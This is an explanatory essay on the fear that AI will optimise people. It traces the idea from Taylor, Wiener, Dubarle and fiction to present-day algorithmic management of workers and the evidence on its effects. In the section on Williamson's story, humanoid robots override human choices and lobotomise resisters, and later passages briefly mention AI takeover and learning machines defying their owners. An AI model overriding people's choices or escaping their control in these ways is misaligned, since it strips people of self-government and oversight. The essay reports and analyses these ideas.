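# The fear that AI will optimise people as well as tasks

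## What does it mean to optimise people, and where did the fear begin?

The fear that AI will optimise people is the worry that computer systems set to raise some measure of success will treat human beings as quantities to adjust. It concerns workers, customers and citizens, and in its extreme form the whole species. People often confuse it with the fear that machines will take jobs, which calls for different remedies. The fear of being optimised is also much older than present-day AI. An engineer, a science-fiction writer, a friar and a mathematician had described most of its parts by 1950.

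An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that raise some number, called its objective, as far as possible. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what somebody really wants. Most objectives are proxies, because what people want can seldom be measured directly. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), the mathematician Norbert Wiener describes a simple example, the engineer Claude Shannon's design for a chess-playing machine. The machine plays out the possibilities two moves ahead, scores each resulting position for such things as the number of pieces and control of the board, and chooses its move by that score. The machine is the optimiser and the score is its objective. The score is also a proxy, since the player wants to win and a high score only tends to go with winning. The same procedure could be applied to people instead of chess pieces.

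### One warehouse, three systems

A warehouse might employ two hundred people to walk the aisles and fetch goods for online orders. The owner wants to send out as many orders as possible for each pound spent.

Suppose the owner buys robots that fetch the goods. This is task automation, in which a machine does work that a person used to do. The optimiser adjusts the robots' routes and the grip of their arms. Some of the pickers lose their jobs, and the optimiser's calculations no longer include them.

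Suppose instead that the owner keeps the pickers and buys software to manage them. It sets each picker's route, break times and target in items per hour, and dismisses anyone who stays below target for a month. The software now adjusts people's pace, hours and employment. It uses items per hour as a proxy for good work, so a picker who stops to repack a broken box or help a new colleague scores worse.

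The software could also select recruits by comparing them with past pickers who stayed and kept up. It could try out messages, bonuses and training sessions, and keep whichever ones produce pickers who accept a shift at short notice and skip breaks without being asked. It would then be reshaping people. Even if the day's instructions stayed the same, the software would change who the pickers are, what they are used to and what they will put up with, until the workforce suited the objective.

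Output in the warehouse depends on the instructions workers get and on what the workers are like. Managing means looking for better instructions for the workers as they are, while reshaping means looking for ways to change the workers too. In practice the two overlap, because chasing a target for years changes a worker's habits, and dismissing slow workers changes who is left. Trying to change people is not always sinister, since teaching and physiotherapy do it too. The worry is about changes that a system selects because they improve someone else's metric, whether or not they benefit the person being changed.

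This is why managing and reshaping people differ from job loss. If a robot replaces a picker, money or another job can partly make up for the lost wage. A picker who stays and works under the software still has the wage, and the complaint is that the person has become a variable in someone else's calculation. Neither unemployment pay nor a healthy employment figure addresses that complaint. Wiener worried about both problems but treated them separately. He wrote that the automatic machine is the exact economic equivalent of slave labour, that anyone competing with it must accept the economic conditions of slave labour, and that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like a joke. His worry about the people who remain employed comes in a different chapter and concerns organisations that use human beings as "cogs and levers and rods", where he thought it mattered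 little that the parts were flesh and blood.

### From the iron yard to the governing machine

Optimising people is older than the computer. In *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor complained that workmen knew their trades better than their managers did and so decided for themselves how, and how fast, to work. He wanted managers to collect that knowledge, reduce it to rules, plan each man's work at least a day ahead and hand him written instructions with the exact time allowed.

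Taylor's best-known case comes from a yard at the Bethlehem Steel Company, where a gang of about 75 men carried "pigs" of iron, weighing about 92 pounds each, up a plank and into railway cars. Each man loaded an average of 12½ long tons a day. Taylor calculated that a first-class man should manage 47 or 48. He inquired into the character, habits and ambition of four candidates and chose a labourer he calls Schmidt, offering him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift, when to walk and when to sit down. Schmidt loaded 47½ tons on the first day, 3.8 times the gang's average, for 1.6 times his old pay. By Taylor's account, he almost never fell short in the next three years.

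The man with the watch is the purest example of managing people, but Taylor's method also included a step that belongs to reshaping, which he described openly. Only about one man in eight in the gang was physically able to keep Schmidt's pace. Taylor could not make the others meet the target, so he built a different gang with men from the rest of the works and the surrounding country. In his defence, Taylor said that the rests mattered as much as the lifting. By his law of heavy labour, a man handling full pigs of iron must be free of any load for 57 per cent of the day, and Schmidt, left to himself, would have worn himself out before noon. Taylor insisted that no task should injure a worker's health and that a man well suited to his job would grow happier and more prosperous at the set rate. But the figures are his own, and he was writing to win over employers. He also thought the ideal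 iron handler resembled an ox, so he probably had not asked Schmidt much about his happiness.

Taylor's objective was tons of iron. Jack Williamson imagined a kinder objective in his story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947). Underhill sells clumsy household androids until a rival firm arrives with sleek black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". At first the humanoids threaten his livelihood. His salesman quits, the bank calls in his loans, and a humanoid invites him to sign over his business because human enterprise is no longer necessary. Then they begin to restrict his freedom to keep him safe. When he drives through cross traffic, a humanoid stops him, explains that driving is too dangerous for people, and looks forward to the day when every human being is "completely supervised" and there will be no need for police.

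Tangent Online's *Dimension X — “With Folded Hands” by Jack Williamson*, a page about the radio version, describes how the humanoids later remove human choice wherever they judge it to be against people's interests, and lobotomise those who resist. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, on the volume that joins the story to its sequel, summarises the result as a ban on anything dangerous, exciting or new. No owner grows rich from this and no robot breaks down. A humanoid that removes every risk fully obeys its motto's instruction to guard men from harm, but the motto doesn't account for what the risk was worth to the person taking it. Williamson added to the fear the idea that a sincerely benevolent objective can still leave people with nothing to do.

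The following year, the idea moved from the household to the state. Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, calls the review a dystopia at the birth of computing, and the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprinted it in full in *Règne machinal* (2021). Dubarle imagined a machine that would gather information on subjects such as production and markets, combine it with average human psychology, and work out how a situation would probably develop under each available measure. He wondered, why not build one for the entire system of political decisions?

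His argument then turns to game theory, the mathematics of players who each choose a strategy in view of the others' choices. If government is a game of this sort, the machine makes the state the best-informed player in every part of it. By playing well, and without violence, the state could then leave every other player to choose between "immediate ruin, or planned co-operation". Dubarle saw a serious obstacle. People change the rules of the game as they react to its results, so forecasts go wrong, as the Gallup poll's did over President Truman's election that autumn. He allowed that this might make the mechanical manipulation of human affairs permanently fruitless. As far as he could judge, only two conditions would make the forecasts stable. Either the mass of players must be ignorant enough for a skilled player to exploit them, perhaps with some method of paralysing their awareness, or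 they must be willing to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players.

Both conditions concern the people rather than the machine. A governing machine that cannot predict free and attentive citizens can therefore do better without being improved, by making the citizens less free and less attentive. Dubarle feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" required conscious injustice, and he called it worse than hell for any clear mind.

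Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but disagreed about where the danger lay. He feared that a group of people would use governing machines to increase their control over everyone else, or that leaders would govern by techniques so narrow that a machine might as well have devised them. He thought something like this was already happening on both sides of the Cold War, without any single machine at the centre. He did not fear that the governing machine would take control of humanity by itself, because it was far too crude. It also could not cope with how much people vary, and would dominate only a society in which the differences between individuals had shrunk to nothing.

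Wiener also saw danger in the machines themselves. He described two ways in which handing decisions to them could go wrong, and took both from stories. In "The Monkey's Paw" a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death at the factory. A decision-making machine that cannot learn follows its instructions just as literally. A machine that can learn resembles the genie in the bottle, and nothing obliges it to make decisions its owners would have made or would accept. Wiener's warning applied equally to corporations, armies and government offices, whose decisions can be as literal as any machine's. People who share the fear still disagree, as he and Dubarle did, about whether to watch the optimiser or whoever owns it.

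### Software takes the manager's chair

Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003) is set in a fast-food chain called Burger-G. The optimiser is a program named Manna that tells each employee what to do through a headset, step by step, all day. The novella's most original idea is the order in which machines displace people. The narrator says the first real wave of robots "replaced middle management", though everyone had expected them to replace factory workers. Tighter staffing and faster employees save the chain $150 million, and its competitors copy it.

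Brain gives the program new powers with each version. It starts by drawing up schedules. Version 2.0 phones people to remind them of shifts and calls in replacements. Version 3.0 fires them. When a man is late for the third time, it sends him to the back of the shop, where a guard is waiting, and reads him his termination papers through the headset. Version 4.0 compares the time each task takes with an industry average, and tells an employee who takes four minutes and ten seconds to clean a restroom that the average is three and a half minutes. In a large shop, the program routes staff so that they never meet, and the narrator's friend guesses that it counts conversation as waste.

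None of these features gives Manna much power by itself, since a person could leave for another employer. That changes when companies exchange performance records. Someone dismissed by one firm then can't find work at nearly all the others, refusing to come in at ten minutes' notice becomes dangerous, and wages settle at the legal minimum. The program needs very little intelligence for this, but it has to be in use everywhere. Robots with good eyesight come only later in the plot, when they take the manual jobs too and people end up in cheap government dormitories. This is the bleaker of the two futures Brain describes; the other is hopeful. The novella is fiction and is not evidence about real firms, but it gives the fear a mechanism specific enough to check against them.

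Brain's story stays close to Taylor, and many commentators describe real management by software as Taylor's system with better instruments. Stark and Vanden Broeck (2024) disagree in *Principles of Algorithmic Management*. They argue that scientific management treated people as programmable machines and belonged to the factory, whereas algorithmic management uses machines that learn and reaches people whom no firm employs. In their example, a shopper on a social media platform makes one click that buys a product, orders a component from a supplier several steps up the supply chain, records the shopper's tastes and location for advertisers, and signals the purchase to friends. The shopper has no boss but has done something useful for several companies. If they are right, an account of the fear that covers only the workplace leaves out much of it.

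The legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger had already applied the idea beyond the workplace in their book *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018). Alan Turing's test checks whether a machine can pass for a human being. Frischmann and Selinger reversed it, asking when an environment leads people to behave like simple machines. One of their main examples is the online contract. Nobody has time to read the terms, and they can't be negotiated, so clicking "I agree" is the sensible response every time, until it becomes a reflex. They argue that small, convenient steps like this add up, and that people can lose the habit of deliberating without ever deciding to give it up.

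Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, argues that companies have a commercial motive to shape people's behaviour. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, Zuboff (2019) describes how Google at first used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine. Under pressure from investors after the dot-com crash of 2001, it began using them to predict which advertisements people would respond to, and its revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Companies then competed to make better predictions, first by gathering more data and later by gathering more varied and intimate data, covering movement, voice and mood. Finally, she argues, they found that the surest way to predict behaviour is to "intervene at its source and shape it". Her cases include the game *Pokémon Go*, which drew players towards shops and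 restaurants that had paid for the visits. In a much-quoted line, she writes that automating the flow of information about people is no longer enough and that "the goal now is to automate us."

Zuboff concludes from the advertising market, as Dubarle did from game theory, that prediction improves when people become more predictable, and that it helps if they do not notice. Her evidence is stronger on what companies are trying to do than on how far they succeed. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that "even if it's just five percent of people", the firm has still made those people do something they would not otherwise have done. The number in this boast is hypothetical, and it would take an experiment to establish the effect. Zuboff sides with Wiener on the question that divided him from Dubarle. In Nesta's *Professor Shoshana Zuboff on Surveillance Capitalism Q&A* she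 blames an economic logic and says that one can easily imagine digital technology without it.

### Three fears under one name

These works describe more than one danger. Taylor's critics and the readers of *Manna* fear harm to workers: exhaustion, injury, insecurity, and the indignity of a voice that counts the seconds. This harm falls on identifiable people in identifiable workplaces, so researchers can measure it using wage records, injury rates and interviews.

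Manipulation of users, meaning customers, readers and voters whose choices a system steers for somebody else's benefit, is harder to see. Wiener worried about this too. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* quotes a 1948 passage in which he describes calculated mixtures of messages that sell a brand of cigarettes, a newspaper or a political candidate. The people harmed may be content, but if the system has changed what they want, their contentment is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Because complaints will not reveal the damage, finding it requires comparing people the system has influenced with similar people it has not.

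Williamson and Dubarle wrote about humanity's loss of control over its own future. Underhill's neighbours are safe and well served, and no humanoid cheats them, but together they have lost the ability to decide how to live and to change their minds later. In the most extreme arguments, this loss ends in an AI takeover or human extinction.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. A warehouse can injure its pickers without changing their beliefs, and an app can change the tastes of people who have never had a manager. Evidence for one is therefore weak evidence for the next, and a study showing that scheduling software makes people ill provides almost no evidence about whether a civilisation could lose the power to govern itself. That last possibility is the hardest to test because nobody can run an experiment on a whole civilisation, so the case for it has to rest largely on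 theory and on small models of the problem.

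## How does software manage workers today?

A manager tells people what to do, checks how they did it, and rewards or punishes them accordingly. The economist Richard Edwards named these jobs direction, evaluation and discipline in 1979. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) uses his scheme to sort the research on software that does these jobs, and finds two methods for each. Employers use software to direct workers by restricting what they can see or choose and by recommending a next step. They use it to evaluate workers by recording what they do and by rating it, and to discipline them by replacing those who fall short and rewarding those who don't. Little of this requires advanced AI, and much of it can be done with a clock, a threshold and a list of names. One device often does two or three of the jobs.

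### The scanner in the warehouse

Much of what outsiders know about pace tracking comes from France, where the data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's warehouse company €32 million after investigating how it monitored staff. France's highest administrative court later cut the fine and accepted three indicators CNIL had ruled unlawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

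A law firm's note on the case, BCLP's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32m fine against Amazon France Logistique*, describes workers identifying themselves with a handheld scanner, which also gives them their instructions. Amazon continuously collected data from the scanners and turned it into hourly rates, idle time and measures of quality in real time. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* puts the number of quality indicators at 43. A supervisor could look up each worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour, the time worked and any interruptions.

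The European Data Protection Board's *Employee monitoring* describes the three disputed indicators, which all measure the time between one scan and the next. The "Stow Machine Gun" signals an error when two scans are less than 1.25 seconds apart. "Latency under ten minutes" records interruptions of one to ten minutes, and "idle time" those of ten minutes or more.

Software can flag a worker shelving goods when the gap between two scans is shorter than 1.25 seconds or longer than one minute. Two scans one second apart count as an error, because the worker may not have looked at the item. A four-minute gap for a trip to the toilet counts as latency, and a twelve-minute gap caused by a jammed conveyor counts as idle time.

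The calculation counts time without scans as time without work, so moving bins or training a new colleague can register as idleness unless somebody records a reason. Amazon told SecurityWeek that the idle-time measure existed to find and fix problems in the supply chain, not to control a worker's every movement. It nevertheless said it would switch off the fast-scan signal and raise the idle warning from ten minutes to thirty. A jammed belt and a tired worker leave the same gap in the data, so the measure can serve either purpose, depending on who checks it and what they are looking for.

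### A day's rota as an optimisation problem

Scheduling software decides when people work. It takes in past sales for each hour of the week, along with such things as the weather and public holidays, and forecasts how many staff the business will need in each hour. The rest is a textbook problem. List every shift the business could offer. Let cₛ be the wage cost of shift s, xₛ the number of people who work it, and dₜ the number of staff needed in hour t. The software then looks for the whole numbers xₛ that

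minimise the sum of cₛxₛ over all shifts s,

subject to this condition for every hour t: the xₛ of all shifts that include hour t add up to at least dₜ.

The first line is the objective, the wage bill. The second is a constraint, which makes sure that enough people are present.

Take a sandwich shop that opens from 11:00 to 21:00 and pays £12 an hour. It is forecast to need three workers at lunch, one in the afternoon and three in the evening. If the shop offers only unbroken shifts of seven or eight hours, it needs six people: three from 11:00 to 18:00 and three from 14:00 to 21:00. Fewer wouldn't be enough, because nobody who works the first hour can also work the last.

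If the software can use shifts as short as three hours and give one person two shifts in a day, four people are enough. Ana and Ben each work from 11:00 to 14:00 and again from 17:00 to 21:00. Chloe works from 11:00 to 17:00, and Dev from 17:00 to 21:00.

| | Staff needed | On duty with long shifts | On duty with short shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00–14:00 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 14:00–17:00 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
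| 17:00–18:00 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 18:00–21:00 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Paid hours in the day | 24 | 42 | 24 |
| Wage bill | £288 | £504 | £288 |

The shop saves £216, or 43 per cent. Under the old rota Ana earned £84 for seven hours and finished at 18:00. She still works seven hours for the same pay, but they now stretch from 11:00 to 21:00, with a three-hour unpaid gap in the middle. Nobody intended to inconvenience her, but the software's objective doesn't count the gap.

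Charging the shop for the gap between Ana's shifts would not necessarily help her. In another rota, Ana and Ben work only the lunch shift and two more people come in for the evening. It also costs £288, so the software could currently choose either rota. If the shop had to pay even £1 for each hour of Ana's gap, the software would always choose the six-person rota, and Ana would go home at 14:00 with £36.

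Forecasts also change during the day. Suppose that at 15:00 the weather turns and the evening now needs only two people. Removing one evening shift saves £48 whether Ana, Ben or Dev loses it, so the program needs another way to choose between them. Employers already use performance scores for this, which makes the rota a means of discipline as well as direction. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's science service, lists cancelling shifts on the basis of such scores among the practices it surveyed.

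### Apps that assign jobs and set the pay

Ride-hailing and delivery apps match drivers to jobs continuously, without a rota, using each driver's position and the estimated travel time. Suppose two passengers request a car at the same moment. Driver A is two minutes from the first passenger and three from the second, while driver B is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. If A takes the first passenger and B takes the second, their waits total eleven minutes. If the drivers swap passengers, the total is seven. An app that minimises total waiting will therefore send A to the second passenger, even though the first is closer. This makes sense for the fleet, but it looks arbitrary to A, who sees only an offer on a phone and has a few seconds to accept it.

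For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers, who are paid by the job through apps, and 21 other people with a stake in the industry. The workers thought the apps favoured people who worked longer hours or had just joined, but they had no way to check. They also believed teams of people controlled the decisions behind the apps. Some apps showed earnings as they accumulated and explained when rates would rise. Others obscured how they calculated pay, changed rates without workers' agreement, or imposed penalties that could wipe out a week's income. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, but they show how little workers can learn about the system by working in it.

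Software goes furthest beyond what a foreman could do when it sets pay. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal describes companies that pay individuals different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using ever-changing formulas that draw on detailed data about location, supply, demand and the worker's own behaviour. Sellers have long charged customers different prices according to what each will put up with, and Dubal argues that platforms have applied the technique to wages.

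In principle, a company could set each driver's pay using its app's record of the offers that driver has accepted and refused. Suppose driver A usually takes an airport trip for £8, while driver B refuses anything below £10. A company that offers everyone the same rate must pay £10 to be sure of both, but one that sets rates individually can pay A £8 for the same trip. A may be accepting low offers because the rent is due, in which case the company is paying A less for needing the money, even if it knows nothing about the rent. The company can also vary bonuses in the same way, setting each driver's target just above that driver's usual number of trips.

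Dubal's evidence comes from several years of fieldwork among ride-hailing drivers in California, some of whom compared the work to gambling. It is good evidence of what living on such pay is like, but it can't show which data produced a particular offer, because the companies keep their formulas secret. Two drivers' hourly pay can also differ because of ordinary surge pricing, which raises the rate for everyone in a busy area. Dubal's term also covers this. The difference matters a good deal to the fear of being optimised, because companies that set pay individually measure and exploit each driver's willingness to accept less, whereas surge pricing depends on place and time.

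### The scored conversation

A call-centre supervisor can listen to only a small sample of each agent's calls, but software can process all of them. It converts speech to text, checks the text for required phrases, and measures silences, interruptions, speed and tone. It then combines the results into a score.

Suppose software scores each call out of 100, with 30 points for the greeting and legal notices, 30 for the length of the call and 40 for the caller's tone. An agent who spends twenty minutes helping a recent widow close her husband's account could lose all the points for length. If the software classifies grief as dissatisfaction, the agent will lose most of the points for tone too. The score is a proxy for good service, but this call could score low even if the agent handled it well.

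Some call-centre software intervenes during calls. In 2019 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* described a program made by Cogito and used at an insurer's call centre in Rhode Island. It displayed a speedometer when an agent talked too fast, a coffee cup when he sounded sleepy and a heart when he needed to show more empathy. After each call it added up the prompts for his supervisor, and it also notified the supervisor if he minimised the window. In Kellogg and colleagues' terms, the program uses the icons to recommend behaviour and the tally to record it, including when an agent ignores the recommendations.

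Kellogg and colleagues describe software that analyses employees' email and chat to estimate their mood, productivity and intention to leave. People who work from home are monitored too. Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, and the European Labour Authority surveyed people who find work through online platforms. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* reports that two-thirds of respondents had their communications monitored, half had their screens watched, and three-quarters had their time tracked constantly.

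### From a score to a locked account

A workplace that already scores its workers can automate discipline by adding a rule that attaches a consequence to the score. In 2019 Colin Lecher of *The Verge* published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described such a system. It tracked each warehouse worker's productivity and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. At a single warehouse in Baltimore, the company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in a little over a year. The system is close to version 3.0 of the fictional Manna, except that Amazon said supervisors could override it.

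App companies dismiss workers by deactivating their accounts, and workers find out when the accounts stop working. The grounds may include customer ratings, cancelled jobs, location data or a selfie that doesn't match the photograph on file. Suppose an app averages a driver's last 100 ratings and deactivates anyone below 4.6 out of 5. If five passengers who would have given five stars give one star instead, a driver's average falls from 4.75 to 4.55, and the driver is deactivated. None of those passengers decided to dismiss the driver, and they may have been complaining about the traffic.

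Platforms can have legitimate reasons to deactivate a worker's account. The Indian platforms that Kumar and Narayanan studied used selfies and location tracking to prevent fraud. But the people they interviewed also described workers being deactivated without due process and penalised for delays they could not have prevented. A worker who wanted to object usually started with a chat window, which worked badly for complicated cases. The workers asked for a person to take over the complaint within a fixed time.

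### What Taylor would not have recognised

The warehouse scanner combines two of Taylor's tools, the written instruction and the stopwatch. Stark and Vanden Broeck likewise classify Amazon's distribution centres under Taylor's scientific management, and they use the newer term, algorithmic management, mainly for platforms.

Stark and Vanden Broeck contrast platforms with Taylor's system of management. Taylor looked for one best way to do a job and made everyone follow it. A platform sorts people into groups using hundreds or thousands of variables, and may put the same person in a different group by the afternoon. In Taylor's system, workers answered to supervisors, who answered to supervisors of their own. On a platform, customers rate workers without being their bosses, and the company acts on the ratings without having witnessed the work. Stark and Vanden Broeck call this accountability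 "twisted" because it lets the company deflect responsibility for the result.

The distinction fits the deactivated driver well. It is less convincing as a reason to leave out the warehouse, because a scanner can do things that Taylor's man with a watch could not. Kellogg and colleagues write that algorithmic tools can be more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque than earlier forms of control. The first three qualities apply to the scanner as well as the app. Opacity is the sharpest break with Taylor, who told Schmidt exactly what the day's work was and what it paid because he wanted Schmidt to aim for it. A driver whose pay depends on a secret and changing formula can't tell whether working harder will bring in more money.

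### How common is it?

Estimates of how widely software manages workers range from one worker in ten to nine firms in ten, mainly because researchers have counted different things. The highest come from a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, which the OECD used for *Algorithmic management in the workplace*. A later OECD brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, puts adoption at 90 per cent of firms in the United States, an average of 79 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

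A firm counted as an adopter if it had at least one of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The tools did not have to use AI, or even process the data they collected, so an electronic time clock could be enough. The OECD attributes the high totals to this broad definition. In the four European countries, 69 per cent of firms had tools that instruct workers and 67 per cent had tools that monitor them, but only 35 per cent had tools that evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14 per cent used tools to sanction poor performance and 23 per cent used them to reward good performance. Adoption was especially widespread in the United States, where more than three-quarters of managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools.

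The EU's October 2026 Flash Eurobarometer, a poll of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies, produced a lower figure of 42 per cent, which covers companies that use either AI or algorithmic management. According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), the poll defined algorithmic management as digital systems that help managers organise the workforce or support their decisions about tasks, schedules, performance or staffing, including tools that only make recommendations and leave the decision to a person. The most common purpose, at 47 per cent, was customer service and client relations, which need not involve managing staff.

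Reports disagree about the poll's other well-known figure, 36 per cent for monitoring performance and productivity. EUbusiness presents it as a share of all the companies interviewed, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents it as a share of those already using the technology. The second reading must be right, because 47 per cent of all companies can't be using the technology for customer service if only 42 per cent use it at all. About 15 per cent of the companies surveyed therefore use it to monitor performance. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite the 42 and 36 per cent as signs that such systems are quickly becoming an ordinary part of management. The corrected figure supports this less strongly, and one poll can't show how quickly the systems are spreading.

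Companies in the poll also described only 2 per cent of decisions as fully automated, and 90 per cent said that people make the decisions. This is only partly reassuring, because when a supervisor chooses from three names listed by software, the selection of those three may matter more than the supervisor's final choice.

Surveys of workers avoid some of these problems by asking people what happens to them. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 19 per cent of EU employees reported that a computer program monitors their performance, 18 per cent that one allocates their tasks and 10 per cent that one determines their hours. The Joint Research Centre asked similar questions in a different survey and found 21 per cent for tasks, close to Eurofound's result, but 24 per cent for schedules, more than twice Eurofound's figure for hours.

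The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), used the same 2024 survey as Eurofound and reports that algorithmic management affects 42.3 per cent of EU workers. Eurofound's three figures add up to 47 per cent, so they could produce a total of 42.3 per cent only if hardly anyone reported more than one kind. EPRS probably used a wider definition.

On the narrower measures, software monitors or allocates the work of roughly one European employee in five. The practice is most common among clerical workers, technicians and machine operators, and in finance, information and communications, and transport. The Joint Research Centre found that only 2 per cent of EU workers were subject to strong forms of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

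## What does management by software do to workers?

Across dozens of studies, workers under electronic monitoring report somewhat more stress than other workers and, on average, produce little or nothing extra. The evidence on injuries, lost sales and dangerous driving comes from single companies or industries, though two of those studies are much better designed than the typical study of stress. Most researchers have looked at monitoring alone, so there is much less evidence on software that also assigns work and dismisses people.

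### Stress and output

Two teams have carried out meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with a total of 17,512 people, and a later version appeared in a journal in 2022. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from much the same literature. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. The brackets in the table show the 95 per cent confidence interval. If the interval includes zero, the studies are compatible with no effect.

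| Relation of monitoring to | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | .19 (.15 to .23) | .11 (.05 to .17) |
| Overall performance | .05 (−.01 to .12) | −.01 (−.06 to .03) |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 (−.12 to .08) | −.10 (−.16 to −.04) |

These effects are small. If the monitored and unmonitored groups are the same size and stress scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .19 means that the average monitored worker has a higher stress score than about 65 per cent of unmonitored workers. With a correlation of .11, the figure is about 59 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50 per cent.

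Employers usually buy monitoring to raise performance, but neither team found a clear overall gain. Ravid and colleagues found a small gain (.11) in core tasks but none in contextual performance, such as helping a colleague. Siegel and colleagues also found slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored workers (.09), such as loafing or wasting the employer's resources. Some workers may be retaliating for the employer's distrust, or employers may monitor most closely where people already misbehave.

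The same doubt about cause and effect applies to the findings on stress. Siegel and colleagues found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies (.00) but a correlation of .16 in workplaces. Laboratory researchers usually decide at random whom to monitor, so the monitored and unmonitored groups should not differ in any other way. But their tasks are short and nobody's job depends on them; in one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. Workplace studies deal with real jobs, but only three of them were experiments. The others compare people whose employers had already chosen whether to monitor them, and many took place in call centres, where the work might be stressful anyway. A five-minute task is poor evidence about the effects of a year of monitoring, so monitoring probably does add to stress in real jobs, though the .16 correlation may overstate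 how much.

Eurofound's recent work on European employees has the same weakness. Aloisi and De Stefano report that it associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. The finding is useful because it covers current software, whereas half of the studies that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier. But an association can't show whether the software exhausted people or employers introduced it in jobs that were already exhausting.

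Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes when monitoring was more open and less invasive. Stress was higher for every purpose they could test, including when the employer gave no reason, but none of their studies measured stress where the purpose was training. They also found better task performance when the purpose was safety or administration (.20), and no gain when there was no stated purpose (−.05). Siegel and colleagues also compared stated purposes, though not safety, and found no clear differences. Each of these figures comes from only a few studies, so the case for explaining the monitoring is better supported by the evidence on workers' attitudes than by the evidence on their output.

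### Feedback, fairness and a way into work

Supporters of monitoring expect it to lead to fairer judgements than those of a supervisor who has favourites. In ten samples with 2,879 people, Ravid and colleagues found almost no relation between monitoring and workers' sense of fairness (−.04, with an interval from −.16 to .09). On average, workers did not feel that they were treated more fairly, or clearly less fairly. This does not show whether the decisions themselves became fairer, and a worker who lost out under a biased supervisor might gain from software even if the average stayed the same.

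The case for feedback is better. *The Invisible Eye?* describes two field studies of the link between performance and how often employers use electronic assessment. In the first, which followed employees over time, more frequent assessment was associated with better call quality. The second matched data from supervisors, employees and the monitoring system in two call centres. The first result is plausible, because employees who hear about a mistake sooner can correct it sooner. However, call quality is itself a score, and employees may get better at raising their scores as well as at helping callers.

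Feedback also seems to make monitoring harder on workers. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring had a correlation of .27 with stress in studies where workers received feedback from the system, against −.02 where they received none. Job satisfaction was also lower in the studies with feedback. The researchers treated this comparison as exploratory, and the two groups of studies probably differ in other ways. Still, it gives reason not to assume that workers will welcome a running score just because it contains information they can use.

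Monitoring can work well if it measures something close to what the employer wants. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment by Gosnell and colleagues in which airline captains cut their fuel consumption, especially when they had a specific limit to meet. Fuel use is almost exactly what the airline wants to reduce, while items scanned per hour and a caller's tone of voice are much looser proxies for what employers want.

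For many people, the main benefit of an app is that it gives them work at all. Kumar and Narayanan report that workers in India can now sign up on their own and start earning within hours, a process that once took days. Speech-to-text helps some who would struggle with a written form. Some workers had moved from unemployment to steady earnings. But many had taken up app work because they had few alternatives, and it is hard to know how many would have found other work. The benefit also comes mostly from quick recruitment and a large pool of customers, and a platform could keep both while explaining how it sets pay.

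Another Indian study, *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 464 workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. It estimated how much supportive practices, such as training and fair pay, improve performance by making workers feel that they and the platform have lasting obligations to each other. This effect followed a U-shaped curve, at .088 where workers reported the least algorithmic control, .041 in the middle and .092 where they reported the most. The curve describes the effect of supportive practices, so it doesn't show that workers perform best under very little or very strict control. The corresponding effect on well-being was positive and roughly the same at every level of control.

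Arunkumar and colleagues explain the dip as a "murky middle", where software restricts workers without making its rules clear. They argue that under strict control, clear rules show motivated workers how to succeed. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they have not tested it, because their questionnaire mainly measured how intense the control was, not how clear. The curve also disappeared when they used a linear model for one step of the analysis. In addition, workers rated the platform's practices, its control and their own performance in a single survey, so someone in a good mood could have rated all three more favourably. The study therefore gives platforms little reason to tighten control.

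### The truckers' logbook

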